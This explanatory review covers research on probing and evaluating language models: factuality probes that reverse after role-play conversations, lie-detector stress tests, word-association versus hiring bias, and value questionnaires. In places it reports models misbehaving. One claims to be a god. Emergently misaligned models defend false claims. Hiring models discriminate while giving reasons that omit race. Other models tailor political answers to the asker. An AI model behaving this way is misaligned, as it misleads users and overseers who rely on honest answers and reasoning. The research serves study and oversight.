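Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the assistant's side. The first, an excerpt from a previously published conversation, is about whether a language model is conscious. In the second, which a language model drafted, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

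The robust direction still separated the answers to general questions, but it reversed on questions related to each conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
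| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The identity questions count as general in this experiment, but an assistant that claims to be a god might answer some of them differently, such as whether it is a large language model. So the 63.3% may not be an exception to the pattern. "Factual" is also a doubtful label for the consciousness questions. The expected answer to whether the model has subjective experiences is no, but philosophers disagree about whether that is correct, and the answer partly reflects how companies train their models to talk about themselves. The chakras conversation is a cleaner test, and it gave the same result.

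The direction reversed again when the researchers talked to Gemma directly, following the user's side of the consciousness conversation as closely as they could, so the reversal did not depend on who had written the conversation. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, while the 4-billion version changed little, perhaps because it is worse at following a long conversation.

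Fiction had a much smaller effect. After the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin on questions about the story hardly changed. It changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model also called Gemma became conscious, but far less than in the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues tested only two stories and a handful of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions.

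### Steering before the answer

These measurements come from the answer token, after the model has received the answer, so they cannot show whether the direction affects what the model outputs. For the steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues had to fit a different direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the factual answer would be "yes".

Adding this direction in an empty context made the model output "yes" more often, as expected, but adding it after the chakras conversation made the model output "no" more often on the chakras questions. The effect stayed roughly the same throughout the consciousness conversation.

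This result means that a steering method tested on short prompts may have the opposite effect later in a conversation. It is not evidence that the factuality direction itself controls the answers, and Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that it is.

### Did the model change its view of the facts?

The reversals may not be a change in what the model takes to be true. Persuasion would explain why Gemma got none of the chakras questions right after the chakras conversation. But a persuaded model should also hold on to its new view at least for a while, and two further tests suggest that it does not.

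In one conversation, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The researchers gave Gemma the script, and after a few turns the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In the other, they added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user asks the model to review its answers and the model criticises them. The margin moved a long way back towards the factual side but stayed below zero.

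Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model adopts a role and represents answers from that role's point of view, which fits the swings better. This would also explain why replaying a script written by someone else still produces the swings, and why stories have less effect, since the assistant is only the author of a story but makes the claims itself in the conversations.

However, asking a model to play a role does not always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used truth probes to score false statements that these people would have believed, for example that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether. An instruction at the start of the prompt was enough to make the model identify as the character every time,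 but the probes still mostly rated the statements as false. The role did make some difference, as false statements that the character would have accepted scored higher than ones the character would have rejected.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues scored whole statements, while Lampinen and colleagues scored a "Yes" or "No" whose meaning depends on the question before it. Sturgeon and colleagues also put most statements in the user's turn, but they report that placing them in the model's turn made little difference. Perhaps more importantly, Gemma's context included several turns in which the assistant had just argued for the claims being tested. The historical models' context included only a description of a character or a set of biographical questions and answers. Role-play may reverse a probe only when the model's earlier turns already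 argue for a position on the topic, but nobody has tested this directly.

Sturgeon and colleagues also show what a deeper change would look like. They inserted a false claim into a conversation as if the model had said it, then told the model that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. They ran both tests on models trained further on a character's answers, and on models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, an effect called emergent misalignment.

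| Llama 3.3 70B after training on | Rise in probe score (0 = typical false statement, 1 = typical true one) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Narrow harmful examples | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison is rough because the false claims in the first row are about a character's era, while those in the second are mostly about historical atrocities and other charged subjects. It still tests for a changed view better than the probe alone does. If Gemma's replies defended its claims about chakras against a sceptical expert, and its answers to medical questions relied on them, it would be harder to describe the change as role-play. Lampinen and colleagues did not run such a test.

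### Did the probe ever measure factuality?

The model's representation of the facts may instead have stayed the same while the probe measured something else. Opposite day showed that this was true of the first probe. The second probe is harder to dismiss because it had to identify factual answers even when the model was supposed to give false ones, so it could not simply track which answer followed the user's instructions or was more likely.

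The probe could still have relied on what the current speaker believes. Someone playing opposite day still knows that the sun is larger than the Earth, so their beliefs match the truth even though their answers change. In the chakras conversation, the speaker's beliefs and the truth differ for the first time. A probe that measured the speaker's apparent beliefs would have passed the opposite-day training and then reversed, as this one did.

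von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined this kind of confusion in eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 3 27B, which answered either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false answers, particularly when the true and false answers both followed the same description of the character. That comparison is the fairer one, because otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the description.

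To find out why, they built test sets in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. To test instruction-following, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared the correct "(13)" with the incorrect "[11]". To test likelihood, they gave examples in which a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers, so the model came to expect another wrong answer. To test the speaker's beliefs, they described a character who privately holds a false belief and may or may not express it. All eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

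Their own probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three and separated true from false answers best when the models were in character. If that result holds up, the models still represent the ordinary facts while they play a character who denies them. It also suggests that the reversals came partly from the choice of the probe's direction. But a one-line description of a flat-earther is a much weaker influence than a long conversation, so the result may not hold in long conversations.

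Both teams used Gemma 3 27B, so someone could test this fairly easily by applying the new probe to the conversations about consciousness and chakras. If the probe still scored the factual answers higher, Gemma would still represent the facts somewhere, and the original direction would mostly reflect the role. If its scores also reversed, either Gemma's representation of the facts would have changed or the new probe would have a weakness that its three tests missed.

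The most plausible explanation on present evidence combines the role with a flaw in the probe. Under this explanation, the direction measures which answer fits the assistant's position at that point in the conversation. Unless something has given the assistant an unusual position, that answer is nearly always the factual one, so tests on short, isolated questions cannot show whether the direction measures fit or factual correctness.

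### One concept in two formats

Even the format of a question can change the representation a researcher finds. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) studied function vectors, which are compact representations of a task a model has worked out from examples. For instance, after reading "hot → cold" and "big → small", a model infers that it should write opposites. If a researcher adds this task's function vector to the model's activations while it reads only "fast:", the model writes "slow".

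To build a function vector, researchers first look for the attention heads that matter most. They scramble the examples so that the pairs no longer make sense, insert one head's average output from intact prompts, and calculate

effect of the head = probability of the right answer with the insertion − probability without it.

They then add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. Opiełka and colleagues used 20 heads in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 100 in the 70-billion version.

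If this vector represented the concept of an opposite, it should stay much the same however the question is asked. For open-ended questions, the vectors for opposites were similar in English and French. But the vector for multiple-choice questions about opposites was closer to the vector for multiple-choice questions about which category a word belongs to than to the vectors for open-ended questions about opposites. A follow-up paper, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), describes the vectors for one concept in different question formats as nearly at right angles.

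This makes sense given how researchers choose the heads. In a multiple-choice question the model must find a letter in the prompt, while in an open-ended one it must produce a new word. A head that helps with either task raises the probability of the right answer, whether or not it has anything to do with opposites. Looking for heads in three formats at once hardly helped, because 89% of the top 100 stayed the same.

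Opiełka and colleagues then chose heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept. Just three heads gave what they call a concept vector. Its average similarity was about 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vector sometimes represented the correct concept even when the model's answer was wrong, so the model could identify the task and still fail at it.

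To see whether the model used these vectors, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed examples of opposites with examples of French translation, so it was unclear which task the model should do next. Adding the concept vector for opposites pushed the model towards opposites. It also worked better than the function vector when it had been taken from another language or format. But the researchers had to multiply it by ten, and it had much less effect than the function vector when the prompt contained no examples. Overall, the function vector controlled the answer better, even though only the concept vector matched the concept well.

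The method also found no stable vector for "previous" or "next". The models represented the day after Monday differently from the item to the right of an asterisk, and in tasks with asterisks, the representation also depended on whether the items were words or letters.

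## Race and gender in word-association tests and in hiring decisions

The format of a test can also reverse the apparent direction of a bias. In word-association tests, language models tend to pair the word "black" with unpleasant words. But when models screen job applicants, they often invite Black applicants to interview at a slightly higher rate than white applicants with the same résumé. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, has shown stereotyped associations in word-association tests and a preference for Black applicants in hiring tests.

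### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort words. People group flowers with pleasant words faster than they group insects with pleasant words, which psychologists take as a sign that they associate flowers with pleasantness. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted this test to word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, and the journal *Science* published their work in 2017. They used vectors from GloVe, a method similar to Word2Vec, trained on web text.

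Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs four lists, such as 25 flowers, 25 insects, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant words. For each flower or insect, the researcher calculates

association = average cosine with the pleasant words − average cosine with the unpleasant words,

and then compares the two groups:

effect size = (average association of the flowers − average association of the insects) ÷ standard deviation of the associations of all 50 words.

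Suppose there are only four words, with associations of 0.12 for rose, 0.08 for tulip, −0.02 for ant and −0.06 for wasp. The flowers average 0.10 and the insects −0.04, a difference of 0.14. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four associations, 0.073, gives an effect size of 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. If all four associations were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.92. A large effect size means that the two groups hardly overlap, but they may still be very close together. To test whether the result could be due to chance, the researcher reshuffles the flowers and insects into random groups and counts how often the difference is at least as large.

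In GloVe, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, and names common among white Americans were closer than names common among Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also used names from an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers and changed only the name. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, those names were closer to the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list. GloVe doesn't make hiring decisions, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed that being close to pleasant words corresponds to being invited to interview. Under that assumption, the vectors matched the behaviour of human employers.

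WEAT also systematically overestimates bias, according to a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024).

### Julia, Ben and fourteen school subjects

Companies often keep the internal vectors of their chat models private, and training a model to be inoffensive may change what it writes without changing its word vectors much. Bai, Wang and colleagues therefore put the association test into a prompt in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They gave eight models a list of words and two names or group labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and told them to write one of the two after each word. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old.

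The score is

bias = share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit the stereotype − 1,

so 0 means no bias and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. In one response about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" seven subjects, of which five were arts or humanities, and "boy" seven, of which five were sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which scores 1. Because the model has to choose one of two labels each time, a slight but consistent preference can produce the maximum score, much as in WEAT.

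On average, the models showed statistically significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The word "black" produced the strongest racial bias, names of African origin produced less, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none. This suggests that some of the bias comes from other uses of "black", as in "black mood" or "blackmail", just as a vector for "chicken" mixes the animal with the food. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that training models to avoid overt bias makes them less likely to represent race internally, and that this increases their bias on indirect tests. If so, a model could score high for bias here partly because it did not treat "black" as a racial term.

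Scores can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' results on the same test with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but not in others.

### How well the word scores predicted decisions

Bai and colleagues paired each word test with a decision. For example, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models again followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly. When asked to match a Black and a white applicant with jobs as an executive and a secretary, GPT-4 tended to recommend the white applicant as the executive.

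To test whether the word-association score predicted the decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a stereotyped decision change with the word score, and got a coefficient of 0.986. A one-point increase in the score therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.986 ≈ 2.68. The paper incorrectly describes this as an increase of about 2.68 in the chance of a discriminatory decision. If half of the decisions followed the stereotype at a score of 0, then 2.68 ÷ 3.68 ≈ 73% would follow it at a score of 1. The ends of the confidence interval would give 68% and 77%.

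The effect is substantial, but the study's design makes it hard to interpret. When GPT-4 decided who should lead the wedding workshop, its own list pairing "wedding" with Julia was already in the context. It may have been staying consistent with that list, so the same association might not influence a decision made in a new conversation. The decisions also used nearly the same content as the word tests. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the test less realistic, but they think it shows that bias tests predict better when they resemble the decision of interest.

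Word vectors predicted the decisions less well. OpenAI did not give access to GPT-4's own embeddings, so the researchers used vectors from OpenAI's separate embedding models. The correlation between the vector score and the prompted score was 0.36 for individual prompts, so one score accounted for about 13% of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.72 when they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. In Llama3-Chat-8B, whose internal vectors they could use, the two scores agreed for averages but not for individual prompts.

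Earlier studies, such as "Intrinsic bias metrics do not correlate with application bias" by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, had found little relationship between bias in a model's vectors and bias in its applications. Bai and colleagues think mismatched tests may have hidden the relationship. That is possible, but a word test used to screen a model for use in hiring will nearly always be mismatched, because real decisions involve much more than the words on the list.

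Changing the form of the decision also made a difference. When GPT-4 wrote one profile and answered yes or no, instead of dividing two roles between two people, the bias was weaker:

| Proposed role | Member of a marginalised group | Someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Unfavourable | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The paper calls these figures yes-to-no ratios, but they appear to be shares of yes answers. GPT-4 was still more willing to give unfavourable roles to people from marginalised groups. For favourable roles, the difference was small and went the other way, and an interview is a favourable outcome.

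### Adding Meta to a hiring prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied language models' yes-or-no decisions about whether to interview a candidate. They took real résumés from information technology workers and changed the name, email address and pronouns, so the same résumé might belong to Tamika Williams (she/her) or Todd Baker (he/him). They then measured the gap in interview rates between two versions of the same résumés. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the main results average over all four.

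With only these instructions and the résumé, the gaps were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also said that the company had over 200 applicants and could interview only ten. The table shows the difference between Black and white applicants for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which is replaced by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the last row.

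| Prompt | Form of the answer | Gap in favour of Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé only | Yes or no | Near zero |
| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6–9 percentage points |
| With details about Meta | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| With details about Meta and strict selection | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

Across all the models, gaps reached 12 points, always favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but removing the statements hardly changed the result.

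The direction is the opposite of what the word tests would suggest. The difference between models doesn't fully explain this, because Bai and colleagues report that GPT-4o has biases similar to GPT-4's on their tests. The experiments also differ in whether the model compares two people or judges one, and in whether the prompt warns against discrimination. Nobody has varied these separately in the same model, so we can't say which of them reverses the direction.

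Part of the increase between the simple and realistic prompts may be due to how many applicants the models accepted. The four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants in the simple setting, and a small advantage can change few decisions when nearly everyone gets an interview. Mistral Small 24B accepted 87% of applicants in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, and its gap grew from 2 to 11 points. If the model gives each applicant a score, the scores follow a bell curve, and one group receives the same small bonus in both settings, then the gap is roughly proportional to the height of the curve at the cut-off. That height is 0.21 when 87% pass and 0.39 when 40% pass, so a gap of 2 points would grow to about 3.6 points. On these assumptions, most of the 11 points still comes from the added context.

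The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed when they changed the name, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning. In one example, its stated reason for accepting Tamika Williams was that her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, and one of its stated reasons was that most of his experience was in government.

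### Removing race and gender from the activations

Karvonen and Marks then changed the activations of the four open models. They used a separate set of short, machine-written scenarios to find the average activation for each group, and took the difference between the averages as a direction u of length 1 (after some rescaling). For race, say, they then edited the activation v at every token and layer:

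edited v = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' average values of v·u. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, every activation gets the value 2, whichever group the applicant belongs to. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. In another test, the résumés hinted at the applicant's race through a college instead of a name. They mentioned either Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory. The unedited models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse. These colleges differ in more than race, but a direction that the researchers found using other texts removed most of this gap too.

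This is good evidence that the hiring decisions depended on information about race and gender. It also suggests that the model uses the same representation in the simple scenarios and the realistic résumés, since a direction from the scenarios also worked on the résumés. Editing along random directions would be a useful comparison, because changing every token at every layer might affect close decisions for other reasons.

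In at least one model, the edit did more than correct the bias. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but closing even a 12-point gap by raising the disadvantaged group's rate would have increased the overall rate by only 6 points. The same model lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while Mistral and Gemma-2 lost less than half a point.

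### Searching for factors that models don't mention

All of these tests began with categories that the researchers already suspected. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) tried to avoid this by listing biases in word vectors automatically, since an American expert, for example, might not think to test for caste. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases in decisions, looking for details that change a model's decision but that the model does not give as a reason. They tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

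The search starts by sorting the cases into ten clusters of similar texts and taking three from each. A language model reads these 30 cases, without seeing any decisions, and proposes categories that might matter, such as the formality of the writing. For each category, it also writes instructions for adding it to a case, removing it, and recognising it when a model cites it as a reason. Another language model then rejects a category if the edited versions of a case differ in more than that category. This check removed 42% of the proposed categories.

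The studied model decides on both versions of each case. Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 45 applicants succeed only when the category is present and 15 only when it is absent. The gap is 3 percentage points, and McNemar's test, which checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would produce, gives

(45 − 15)² ÷ (45 + 15) = 15,

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001 if the category makes no difference.

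Testing many categories will produce some statistically significant results by chance. With 50 irrelevant categories and the usual threshold of 0.05, a researcher should expect two or three false discoveries. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide 0.05 by the number of categories, which would make the threshold 0.001 here. A split of 45 to 15 would still pass, but a split of 38 to 22, with a probability of 0.039, would pass only if no other categories were tested.

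They also check the results at several stages so that they can stop early, and repeated checking creates further chances for a false discovery. To compensate, the early thresholds are much stricter. With a final threshold of 0.001, a category would need a probability of about 3 in a million to pass halfway through the data. Finally, they discard any category that the model cites in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed. These are some of the factors that remained:

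| Task | Model | Factor | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black applicant | +5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Ability to speak Spanish | +4.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Proficiency in English | +4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | +4.4 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Majority religion | −3.7 |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | White-sounding name | −5.8 |

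In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The effects were in the same directions in the loan and admissions tasks. Most of the hiring effects were between 3 and 5 points. This is smaller than the largest gaps in the earlier experiment, perhaps because these models always reasoned before deciding.

Two checks suggest that the method is fairly reliable. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased in 40 cases, and the search found 34 of the biases, always in the right direction. They also repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B. All five runs found a gender bias, four found a preference for proficient English, and no two runs contradicted each other.

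The researchers report that only 67% of the detected biases have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which is odd for results that passed a much stricter test. They may have calculated the intervals without accounting for the pairing of the cases, which would make the intervals too wide. They also describe their effects as lower bounds, because the strict thresholds exclude borderline results. The number of biases may be a lower bound, but selecting only strong results and stopping early when an effect looks large tend to exaggerate the size of the remaining effects.

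The search covers only factors the model doesn't mention, so a category can affect the model's decisions without appearing in the results. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unmentioned biases in admissions, largely because it mentioned most of the demographic categories. It sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which can lead the filter to discard the category whether or not it affected the decision. The search also relies on a language model to propose each category and describe how to add it, so it is likely to miss categories that are hard to put into words, as Barsalou's ad hoc categories were when people saw the items without a story.

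### Explaining the disagreement

The preference for Black and female applicants recurs across models, companies and tasks, and the opposite word associations also recur across models. Noise is therefore a much less plausible explanation for this reversal, though it could easily explain why word scores and decisions disagree on individual prompts.

The tests may also involve different categories. "Black" in a list of words could be a colour, whereas Tamika Williams and Morehouse College are clues to a person's race. Even when the category is the same, the tests measure different effects. A model could associate a name with unpleasant words and still favour the applicant, because it has also learned how people write about fair hiring. The word test would then correctly measure an association that has little influence on the hiring decision.

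The third possibility is that a model represents race in both settings but uses it only when something in the task triggers its use. The activation edit supports this, since information about race that had little effect on simple decisions had a larger effect on realistic ones. Formal tone and proficient English also affected some models' loan decisions, but they did not consistently affect other tasks. Similarly, an existing bias benchmark had revealed demographic biases in debates and career advice, but when Arcuschin and colleagues adapted it for Gemma-2-9B, they found no significant biases in a decision task.

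For race, the most likely explanation is a combination of different consequences and a task that makes the category relevant. Repeating the word test on Mistral or Gemma with the race direction removed would help separate the two. If the stereotyped pairings of names disappeared along with the hiring gap, both tests would depend on the same representation, and the task would determine how the model used it. If the pairings remained, the word test would be measuring something that the hiring decisions do not depend on. Karvonen and Marks expect that some general associations, such as that between nurses and caregiving, could survive their edit.

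## Values in questionnaires and in real conversations

Most of the word lists and hiring prompts tested categories that researchers had picked beforehand. Questionnaires about values work the same way, because researchers decide which values to include and the model picks from a list of answers. Researchers can instead collect what a model has written for its users and name the values afterwards, a method social scientists call open coding. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has done this with several hundred thousand conversations.

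### Taking away the four options

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the site places them on an economic axis and a social one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier papers that had used the test on language models, ten of which had told the models to pick an option.

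Röttger and colleagues first left that instruction out. Five of their ten models then gave a usable answer to at most one proposition, and even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides, a reasonable position that the test cannot record.

They then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write free text, such as a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This suggests that the format itself affects how readily a model agrees, regardless of the proposition's content. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) mentions this risk and uses both formats. Röttger and colleagues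 also report that the economic answers shifted to the right, but their percentages amount to only 4 of 6 changed answers for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral.

The models' free-text answers were also unstable. GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 propositions in some kinds of text and disagreed with them in others, and Mistral did the same with 10. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting tested.

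### The same question from a Republican

Newer models' answers still depend on the setting. Törnberg and Schimmel (*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. They kept the questions fixed and changed only a sentence about who was asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table covers 500 opinion-poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most.

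| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that when a prompt doesn't say who is asking, models assume they are talking to a researcher who would like a left-leaning answer. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel treat this only as evidence of how models interpret the prompt, since a model's account of itself may not match what causes its answers.

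They also argue that the models have no fixed ideology, because the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because there are only six models and the size of each shift depends on the starting point. If every model ended up in the same place, those that started further left would have moved further. But the shifts are large enough to show that a score from one prompt does little to predict how a model would answer a different audience.

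### Questionnaire scores and likely replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared questionnaires with a test closer to ordinary use. They gave eight open models the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten basic values such as benevolence, power and hedonism. They also took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. Earlier research with 681 people had established how people's values relate to the replies that appeal to them.

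A model's values ranked in a similar order on two versions of the questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between the questionnaire and the reply probabilities was only 0.31.

Song and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's answers depended on which value an item measured. If the labels were random, the expected share would be

(number of values − 1) ÷ (number of items − 1) = 9 ÷ 39 ≈ 0.23.

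The actual share was 0.53 on the questionnaire. For the replies it was about 0.04, the same as for random labels. One explanation is that the wording of questionnaire items makes it obvious what they measure. To test this, the researchers rewrote items from the values questionnaire and a personality questionnaire. For example, they changed "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share fell from 0.49 to 0.24 on the personality questionnaire, but only from 0.53 to 0.43 on the values questionnaire, and the smaller drop could be due to chance.

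Reply probabilities also have weaknesses. Even for people, the value labels explained only 8% of the variation in how they rated the replies, compared with 2% expected by chance. A reply's probability also depends on its length and on how common its words are, much as sentence probability did in Lepori and colleagues' study of impossible events. Adjusting for length did not remove the gap between the methods, but a noisy measure could still hide a modest tendency. The models also did not write the replies, so this method could not detect a value that none of the candidate replies expressed.

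### 308,210 conversations with Claude

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started from what Claude wrote in a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective inquiry, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy".

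First, Claude 3.5 Haiku removed conversations that mainly required facts. It would remove a request for the capital of France, for example, but keep one for a two-week itinerary in Italy. This left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the values the assistant had expressed, in one to four words each. Its instructions were to look for places where the assistant helped users achieve their own values, introduced other considerations or redirected a request. A separate prompt listed the values users had stated explicitly. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations, and the system discarded any label that occurred in only one or a few of them.

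This produced 3,307 values for Claude, with an average of four mentions per conversation, and 2,483 for users. The table covers the five commonest values on each side and gives the share of conversations in which Claude or the user expressed them:

| Value | Claude | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | Not in the top ten |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | Not in the top ten |
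| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Directness | Not in the top ten | 1.5% |

Three-quarters of Claude's values each made up less than 0.04% of occurrences. To organise the values, the researchers turned the labels into vectors, grouped them with k-means, and had a language model name the groups and assign each value to one. They repeated this at higher levels and then edited the names by hand. This produced 266 groups, which were sorted into 26 larger groups and then into five top-level ones. The researchers had chosen the number five in advance, so it isn't a finding about Claude. The top-level groups were practical (31.4% of mentions), epistemic, meaning related to knowledge and reasoning (22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%).

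Finally, six people checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted Claude's list of its values in 79 of them (98.8%). But the reviewers were shown the list and judged only whether it was reasonable, so several different lists could have passed for the same conversation. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other.

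### How the values changed with the task and the user

Some values were much more common in particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" was associated with relationship advice, "historical accuracy" with controversial historical events, and "human agency" with discussions of technology ethics. Huang and colleagues measured each association with

residual = (observed count − expected count) ÷ √(expected count × (1 − share of the value) × (1 − share of the task)).

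Suppose there are 100,000 mentions of values, of which 200 are "healthy boundaries" and 2,000 come from relationship advice. If the value and the topic were unrelated, about 200 × 2,000 ÷ 100,000 = 4 mentions would fall into both groups. If there are 30, the residual is 26 ÷ √(4 × 0.998 × 0.98) ≈ 13.1, far above the study's threshold of 4.33. Yet "healthy boundaries" would still account for only 1.5% of the mentions in relationship advice. With ten times as much data and the same proportions, the residual would rise to 41.6. A larger residual is therefore stronger evidence that an association exists, but the association may be no stronger. Huang and colleagues sometimes treat the strength of the evidence as the strength of the association.

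Even the most stable values varied a lot in frequency across tasks. For "transparency", which varied least, the standard deviation was 1.23 times the average.

Claude often expressed the same values as the user. When it supported the values a user had expressed, it repeated at least one of them 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. Strong resistance occurred in only 3.0% of conversations. Users who expressed "deception" as a value were mostly trying to get harmful or explicit content, and Claude's replies to them were associated with "ethical integrity" and "harm prevention".

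### Claude as the analyst

A Claude model wrote all the labels, and Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. Huang and colleagues see the match between their taxonomy and these three principles as a sign that Claude generally behaves as intended. But a model trained on these principles may also describe what it reads in terms of them, so the match may partly reflect how Claude labels conversations rather than how it behaves in them.

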